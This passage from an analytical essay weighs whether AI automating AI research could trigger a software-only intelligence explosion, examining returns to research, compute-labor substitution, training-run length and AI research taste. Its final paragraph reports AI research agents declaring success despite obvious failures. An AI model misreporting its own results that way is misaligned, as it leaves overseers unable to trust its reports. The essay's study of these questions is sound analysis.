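Eth and Davidson argue that these estimates are too low for AI. The estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, and including these might double r. They also leave out abilities that older systems lacked no matter how much computing power they used, which might double r again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is therefore that r is roughly 1 to 4. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, so a value of 1 to 4 for software would not be unusual.

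The vision estimate measures how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much research AI can do on a given number of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency in training models and efficiency in running them tend to improve together. In OpenAI's analysis of image recognition, the compute needed to run a system halved every 15 months, and the compute needed to train one halved every 16.

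An r below 1 would not rule out a burst of rapid progress. If full automation cut the time for the first doubling to a month, an r of 0.7 would make each later doubling take 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate and adjust it for conditions after AI has taken over the research, with chips held fixed.

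| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces smarter models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer collect the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
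| Subtract 0.5 | Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI found 16 months, but it measured only the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which excludes gains that depend on larger scale.

The result is close to the starting point because large corrections cancel out, and small changes to them matter. For the doubling in the second row, Davidson and Houlden drew on toy machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would make the final r about 1.0, which is the threshold, while using 2.5 would make it about 1.5.

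Their 60% chance of acceleration also depends on how wide they judged the uncertainty to be. They set the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median (0.4 and 3.6) and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1. The odds therefore come from the median and width they chose rather than from a statistical test.

### How far software can improve

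Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling in their model, where r reaches zero, by comparing AI training with human learning. A common estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so thirty years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. If the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for error in both figures, they put the gap at two to six factors of ten.

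Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much more efficient than human learning a learning process could be. They think the largest gain would come from more data, which could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Developers of language models get the best results from about 20 pieces of training data for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, so it may be badly undertrained for its size. Better-chosen material might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100. With several smaller gains, the total comes to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. They lower the top of the range to 10 factors of ten because some of the gains may overlap.

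Adding the two gaps gives the model's range of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden admit that this range involves a lot of guesswork, and the largest efficiency gain they found on record was a factor of 100. Even a distant ceiling matters, because r falls as software approaches it. In their last adjustment, they assume the ceiling is ten factors of ten above present software and expect three of those to be used up by 2030. If the ceiling were only six factors of ten away, the same adjustment would leave r at 0.85 instead of 1.2.

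On this assumption, r is also more likely to be above 1 if AI automates research early, because human researchers would have used up fewer of the available improvements by then.

### What counts as research effort

All of these estimates need a measure of research effort, and the usual measures have serious gaps. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses shortcut links between layers that owe much to work in computer vision. Counting the staff of AI companies misses academic research that the companies use. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. Erdil and colleagues make the general point that in a young field, a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster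 than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base.

A larger problem is that papers and staff leave out experiment compute. If computing power produced part of the past progress, researchers get too much credit for it. OpenAI's growth since late 2022 allows a calculation that includes both inputs:

r = g_A / (s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff, and s is the share of research output due to compute. The rates are continuous, so 1.1 means tripling each year. OpenAI's compute spending grew at about 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold).

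The share s comes from the company's budget, on the theory that firms in a competitive market spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company, raises this to about 75%. A middle value is 0.67. Then

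r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is the return when compute and labor grow together. In a software-only intelligence explosion only labor grows, so the return has to be multiplied by labor's share of 0.33, which gives about 0.32, far below the threshold. The same adjustment would cut the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5 and put any estimate below 3 under the threshold. This adjustment assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and labor, and a lower elasticity would make acceleration even harder.

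Fairly similar growth rates can also put r close to 1. Suppose that having a tenth of the compute would slow researchers by a factor of 2.5, which makes compute's share 0.4 instead of 0.67. Suppose also that each year compute grows fourfold and the workforce doubles, after allowing for the lower skill of new hires. Because some effort is duplicated, that doubling may help only as much as making the existing staff 1.6 times as fast. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, r is 1.5 before the discount for fixed compute and 0.9 after it. If efficiency grows fourfold, r is 0.99 after the discount. With r this close to 1, the odds of acceleration are about even.

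Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for fixed compute, because they doubt that past compute growth helped as much as it seems. The most informative experiments are close in size to the largest models, and those models have grown as fast as the supply of chips, so companies can run no more of these experiments than before. If only these experiments matter, compute growth contributed nothing to past progress, and losing that growth would not lower r. The OpenAI figures would then give 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. The same data can therefore give 0.32 or 1.3, depending on whether researchers still learn anything useful from small experiments on old model sizes.

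The growth equation may not apply. Economists developed it for an economy whose inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the inputs many times within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough sudden increase in their number would produce any amount of progress immediately. It is therefore a poor guide to the first months after automation, even if r is correct.

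### Better data and larger training runs

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) asks where measured efficiency gains come from by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs do not look very different.

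The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what passes for algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic data, which other models write. They also spend billions of dollars on data and training environments. Training a small model on a larger one's output can make the small model look extremely efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

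If Millidge is right, estimates of r omit much of the effort behind past progress, because counts of papers or research staff leave out the people and money that went into data. Including that effort would lower r, since the same progress would have taken more work. An AI workforce might also be unable to replace data written by human experts. But AI systems can filter data, write new problems, check the answers and build training environments. If they do this well enough, better data could drive a software-only intelligence explosion. How much the objection lowers r therefore depends on how much data work still needs people.

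Some gains also appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure what each contributed, and found that together these innovations explained less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest depends on scale. As Epoch AI describes the results, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The trend implies a factor of more than 20,000 at 10^23.

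Efficiency can therefore appear to improve every year without any new ideas, because companies train larger models with existing methods. In standard estimates of r, that improvement counts as researchers' work, but it would stop if training compute stopped growing. The evidence is still limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10^18 operations, so their figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Scale also doesn't easily explain 2025, when models improved considerably with little growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

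### How fast efficiency is growing

The growth rate of efficiency is itself uncertain. Many estimates of r for language models use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models.

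Later work mostly gives higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, has a main estimate of sixfold a year, and its other methods give 10- and 20-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI's figure describes the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Copying a stronger model's output helps developers catch up but does not by itself allow a leading company to go further with the same chips, so the MIRI figure is probably too high for calculating r.

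At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. This excludes better data and gains from scale, two of the main suspected sources of progress.

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Most of the estimates use public data on a few models, and there are almost no public figures for the compute used after the main training. Many also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Relaxing that assumption might lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

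Raising yearly growth from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r, because the calculation uses the logarithm of growth. Epoch AI expects r to rise "several-fold", which is more than this calculation supports. The table applies four growth rates to the three ways of treating compute described above.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if compute's share is 0.67 | r if compute's share is 0.4 | r if past compute growth did not help |
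|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 3-fold | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 6-fold | 0.52 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 0.67 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With a compute share of 0.67, efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year for r to exceed 1. With a share of 0.4, fourfold growth is enough, and if past compute growth did not help, 2.4-fold growth is enough. Settling the question therefore requires a better estimate of what compute contributes, as well as better measurements of efficiency. The higher rows may also overstate r, since the fastest efficiency estimates cover recent years, when effort may also have grown faster.

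The table also leaves out Davidson and Houlden's upward corrections for smarter models, which would roughly double every entry, and their downward corrections for gains that need larger training runs. Nobody has measured either correction well. Epoch AI judges that faster efficiency growth makes a software-only intelligence explosion more likely, but that dependence on scale reduces the likelihood by somewhat more. It puts the probability of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year at about 15%.

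## Can AI labor make up for limited computing power?

Automating AI research would increase the supply of research labor much faster than the supply of chips. If better researchers can learn more from each experiment, progress could keep accelerating on the chips a company already has. If they can't, most will end up waiting for results. Much of the debate is about one parameter in the standard formula economists use to combine two inputs.

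### The formula and its ceiling

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula is

R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor from people and AI together, and R is research output. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) describes how much compute matters relative to labor today, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0 means an elasticity of 1, and a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

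Suppose α is 0.5, ρ is −0.2, and labor grows tenfold while compute stays the same. Then 10^−0.2 is 0.63, its average with 1 is 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives 2.8, so ten times the labor produces 2.8 times the research. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches 0.5^−5, or 32. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^α × L^(1−α), which has no upper limit.

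| ρ | Elasticity | Research with 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |

If a company with 2,000 researchers could run the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate, it would have about 10,000 times the labor. At that scale, the value of ρ changes the result by a factor of 25. With ten times the labor, ρ hardly affects the result, so companies' experience with today's AI tools provides little evidence about its value.

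The ceiling also depends on α, the weight given to compute. With ρ at −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.67 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 7, and reducing it to 0.4 raises the ceiling to nearly 100. Both 0.67 and 0.4 are plausible estimates of how much compute has contributed at OpenAI.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when progress on fixed chips would accelerate without limit. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight must exceed 1. If it is below 1, research output eventually stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

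A ceiling would still allow a burst of progress. Suppose ρ is −0.2, λ and β are both 1, efficiency now doubles every six months, and automation multiplies labor by 10,000. Efficiency would then rise almost thirtyfold in the first year, or nearly five doublings instead of the usual two. In the second year it would double only once, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output barely grew.

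### Evidence from other industries

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop any software-only intelligence explosion. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that at that value, the explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold.

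Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 with equal weights. But these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and a software-only explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well.

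Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms can reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. Reorganizing a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. That assumes there are productive ways to do AI research with little compute.

Davidson sees several ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers can test an idea on a small model first, which has no clear equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They can also work on methods that need few large experiments. Eth and Davidson's examples are better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. The CES formula treats both labor and compute as essential, but a company with several ways to improve its AI needs only one that uses little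 compute.

Davidson discussed with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labor, and he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, a judgment about research practice rather than a measurement. He gives a 10–40% probability that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more chips. Epoch AI's later estimate of 15% falls within that range. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed compute.

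### Cheaper experiments and bigger models

Davidson also questions whether a fixed number of chips means a fixed number of experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If the same improvement also lets it run twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, so research output doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1.

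This reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson imagine a company whose best model is a "GPT-12". Its researchers might learn little from experiments on models the size of GPT-3, and might have to train something closer to a GPT-10. Better methods would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but the company would also use them to train a more capable model, which would then require more demanding experiments. The number of experiments near the frontier would stay the same.

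Davidson answers that the number of such experiments fell over the past decade, as training runs outgrew the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. A company could also stop making its models larger for a while and use each efficiency gain to run more experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They write that if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is not possible.

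### Are labor and compute in balance today?

Setting α to 0.5 assumes that labor and compute matter equally now. Commenters on Davidson's argument object that the formula gives absurd results from other starting points. For a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, setting α to 0.5 and ρ to −0.4 implies that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed the company up less than sixfold. Real AI companies, with ordinary human staff, are already far more than six times as fast as that researcher would be alone.

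The history of the field raises a similar problem. The commenters estimate that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, while research labor grew by three or four. If the two are in balance now and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which the commenters find hard to believe.

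Davidson defends the assumption of rough balance. AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be nearly worthless at the margin. But he accepts that the historical record is evidence against a ρ below −0.2, at least when K stands for raw computing power. The objection is weaker if K stands for the number of experiments near the frontier, because that number has changed much less.

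### What four AI companies bought

Economists can estimate the elasticity from how companies respond to price changes. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace labor with compute will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will buy about as much per employee as before, so compute will take a smaller share of its budget.

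Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, and fitted the equation

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

The slope σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. The estimate is 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises by about 2.6% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. This suggests that labor and compute can easily replace each other, so a fixed supply of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

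Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute to the equation as another variable to explain what companies bought. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments near the frontier.

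The results differ because the two versions explain the rise in compute per employee differently. In the raw-compute version, companies bought more compute because chips became cheaper, so they seem very willing to substitute compute for labor. In the frontier-experiment version, they bought more because their models grew and testing ideas at a useful size took more compute. Although each operation became cheaper, training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Once the equation accounts for model size, relative prices explain almost none of the increase.

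Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. Adding training compute changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were correct, but the data behind the frontier-experiment version are worse. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the inputs they want to study. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the frontier-experiment version fits 98% of the variation.

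The two versions still give very different elasticities, 2.30 and −0.01, when only DeepMind's data is used. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, so labor and compute no longer look like easy substitutes. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let research become about 300 times as fast.

Later spending estimates cast more doubt on the one-third ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. By that estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs. A wrong ratio would not bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows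 whether it did.

The OpenAI figure is approximate. Epoch AI based it on press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over several years. Those reports relied on documents for investors that included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and estimated the total at $5 billion, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The remaining $4.5 billion includes the cost of generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments.

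These estimates suggest companies have few spare chips to move into experiments. If OpenAI had canceled every final training run in 2024, it could have increased its other research compute by only about 11%. Companies have instead bought more compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. For 2026, it committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

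More recent work has not narrowed the range. In October 2026, Tadepalli wrote that published estimates of the elasticity between research compute and labor run from perfect complements to substitutes. The value Tadepalli uses, 0.61 from GATE, is a different elasticity, which describes how easily AI labor can replace human labor.

### What small experiments can miss

If researchers could reliably predict the behavior of large models from small ones, they would need few frontier-sized experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a method it had already chosen would perform at a larger size. Finding a better method also requires predicting which of several candidates will improve most with scale.

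Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an early-style one that lacked four later improvements. The modern model's advantage stayed roughly constant as both models grew. Small experiments are enough to find improvements of this kind.

The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design matters much more, and it grows with scale. In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain.

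The most valuable change of the period would have looked like one of several modest improvements if it had been tested only on very small models. Some future methods might even work worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. AI researchers with plenty of time but few chips could overlook such methods, even if they designed their tests carefully.

But Gundlach and colleagues found the growing advantage of Transformers by training models of several sizes and comparing how quickly each design improved with size. The models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Automated researchers could run the same comparison for thousands of ideas. Small models, however, cannot yet provide a precise forecast. The revised total gain of 3,360-fold is well below the more than 20,000-fold gain that Epoch AI had described based on the earlier trend, although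 Epoch AI's figure was for somewhat larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### The time needed to train each model

Even unlimited chips would not remove every delay, because each new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues write that the longest training runs can take three months or more. If AI researchers need a better model before they can make their next large advance, the length of these runs limits how often they can make such advances.

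A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some capability. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company with a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could use all of it to train a more capable model, or it could finish training in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to put toward capability. During rapid progress, companies would have good reason to choose the shorter run, since a model could be outdated by the time a long run ended.

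Suppose the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before. An unlimited series of runs would fit into eight months. If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, the series would take 20 months. The first ten runs would take about seven and a half months at 75%, 13 months at 90%, and 20 months if runs never got shorter.

Eth and Davidson also report a rough model in which Davidson compared continuous retraining with an imaginary case where every discovery improves the AI immediately. He estimated that retraining would make the path from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI one to three times as long. By this estimate, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. He assumed that developers can build on earlier training instead of starting over for each generation, which shortens the delay.

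Companies can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. If a company uses an efficiency gain to shorten training runs, it cannot also use that gain to build better AI researchers, so progress accelerates less than in the simple series. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r might not stay above 1 if training runs also had to keep getting shorter.

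### An experiment that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure the elasticity. Past purchases cannot show what a company would have discovered with a different mix of labor and chips, but researchers could assign that mix at random in a trial.

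In such a trial, research teams would receive the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. Some would get more people or AI agents, and others more computing power. The organizers would then test every team's best method on a larger model that no team had used. With small changes in each input, we could estimate α, which describes how much labor and compute matter today, but measuring ρ would require much larger changes.

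Cutting compute would create a large imbalance between labor and compute more easily than hiring a hundred times as many researchers. In the CES formula, the two changes have the same effect, apart from the overall scale of research. With equal weights, a team that loses 90% of its compute should keep 32% of its normal speed if ρ is 0 and 28% if ρ is −0.2, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. A team that loses 99% should keep 10% if ρ is 0, 6% if ρ is −0.2, and only 3% if ρ is −0.5.

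The trial would also have to vary the size of the model that teams try to improve. Some teams could have the same labor and experiment compute as the others but work toward a model ten times as large. If they made as much progress as the others, Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version would be closer to the truth. If they progressed as slowly as teams with a tenth of the compute, progress would depend on the number of frontier-sized experiments a team can run.

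A short trial would probably make compute look more limiting than it would be in the long run, because teams need time to develop methods that suit their resources. A trial with small models might have the opposite bias, since it could miss problems that appear only at the frontier. Only a few companies have enough chips to test for those problems directly. It would be cheaper for AI companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, experiments and the chips that run AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

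## Can AI supply research taste?

A company that cannot get more chips can still choose its experiments better. Suppose its researchers have 100 candidate ideas, five of which would work, and enough compute to test ten. If they choose at random, they will find half a working idea on average. If research taste lets them choose ideas that work one time in five, they will find two, four times as many. With enough compute to test all 100, they would find all five either way, and taste would only help them do so sooner. Research taste therefore matters most when experiment compute is scarce, which is also when extra labor helps least. If AI systems lack taste, people will still have to choose the experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues list as one reason human labor could remain a bottleneck.

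### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats taste as a multiplier:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimentation a company gets from its coding labor and experiment compute. A fixed stock of chips caps throughput but not taste.

In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the top one in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. A survey of twelve people gives this shape some support, because their answers implied roughly the same gain per standard deviation near the top as across the whole upper half. The model puts AI on the same scale and assumes it gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45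 times as well as the median researcher. No human has ever been that far above the median, so the survey can't show whether that level of taste is possible.

AI takes over choosing experiments from the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste is then the average across everyone who chooses experiments. The model's figures imply the following gains.

| AI's level of taste | Taste relative to the median researcher | Company's average taste relative to having no AI |
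|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1 | 1.1 |
| Top one in ten | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Top one in a thousand | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Twice as far above the median as the top one in a thousand | 13.7 | 12.5 |

An AI with the taste of the median researcher hardly helps, while one with the taste of the best more than triples research effort. But averaging taste across researchers is questionable, because in a real company a few of the best may set the direction for everyone else. The company's taste would then already be close to 3.7, and an AI that only matched those researchers would add very little. Most of the gain would have to come from AI with better taste than any human.

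The rate at which AI taste improves determines whether better taste alone can sustain an acceleration. In the model's version of the growth equation,

growth rate of A = taste × throughput / A^β

Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If chips are fixed and throughput has reached its ceiling, effective compute rises only with algorithmic efficiency (A). Taste is then proportional to A^m, and

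growth rate of A = constant × A^(m−β)

If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating until it nears physical limits. The modelers call this a "taste-only singularity". The condition is hard to meet, since the computer-vision estimate of r, 1.4, implies a β of about 0.7 if λ is 1. Taste would then have to improve fivefold for every tenfold gain in efficiency, which is more than the gap between the median researcher and the top one in a thousand.

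With Lifland's settings, 38% of simulations meet the condition. In his median case, m is about four fifths of β, which falls short of the condition. In the calculations behind "AI 2027", m was about twice β. Nobody has measured m, so the 38% reflects how widely Lifland spread his guesses about m and β.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares the choices of AI models with those of researchers. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with its model, Claude, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several versions of Claude saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher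 had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These figures do not show that Mythos Preview makes better decisions than the researchers overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers' choices had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were as poor as the detours. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since the models faced the same moments, but with a sample of 129, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the judge came from the same family of models as those it judged.

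Larger choices, such as which project to pursue, are harder to score because experts disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers' preferences initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments the researchers were strongly confident in. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%. On those pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were hard to distinguish statistically from chance.

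The low initial agreement is a problem for the AI Futures Model as well as for the AI systems. The model treats taste as a single quantity, with the best researchers several times better than the median. If that is right, experts should usually recognize the better of two proposals, unless the proposals are nearly equal in value. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not which proposals would have led to useful results.

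In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which of an AI agent's candidate solutions was most promising before the agent ran them, and measured the effect on the agent's results. One version read the plans, the code and the results of earlier attempts, and another also ran small pilot experiments. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with the first version and 0.729 with the second. With either version, the agent needed about 15 hours to reach the level it otherwise reached in 24.

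That saving is a factor of 1.6, or slightly more than one standard deviation of human taste in the AI Futures Model. The comparison is loose, because the factor measures how much guidance helped one agent, not how that agent compares with people. But the saving is direct evidence that AI judgment can already replace some experiment compute, at least on tasks with a clear score.

### From ideas to results

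Language models are good at proposing ideas that look original. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas and reviewed them alongside a language model's, without knowing the source of each. They judged the model's ideas to be more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds. The scores of the model's ideas then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which eliminated their lead. Reviewers had overrated the model's ideas when judging only the proposals, so proposals alone are weak evidence of research taste.

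AI systems that run whole projects also tend to fail after the idea stage. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper with six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and an experimental conference that required AI first authors accepted the fourth. Weak taste in designing experiments was one of six recurring problems. The agents also declared success despite obvious failures, drifted from their plans and lost track of earlier work, so better taste would not have been enough.

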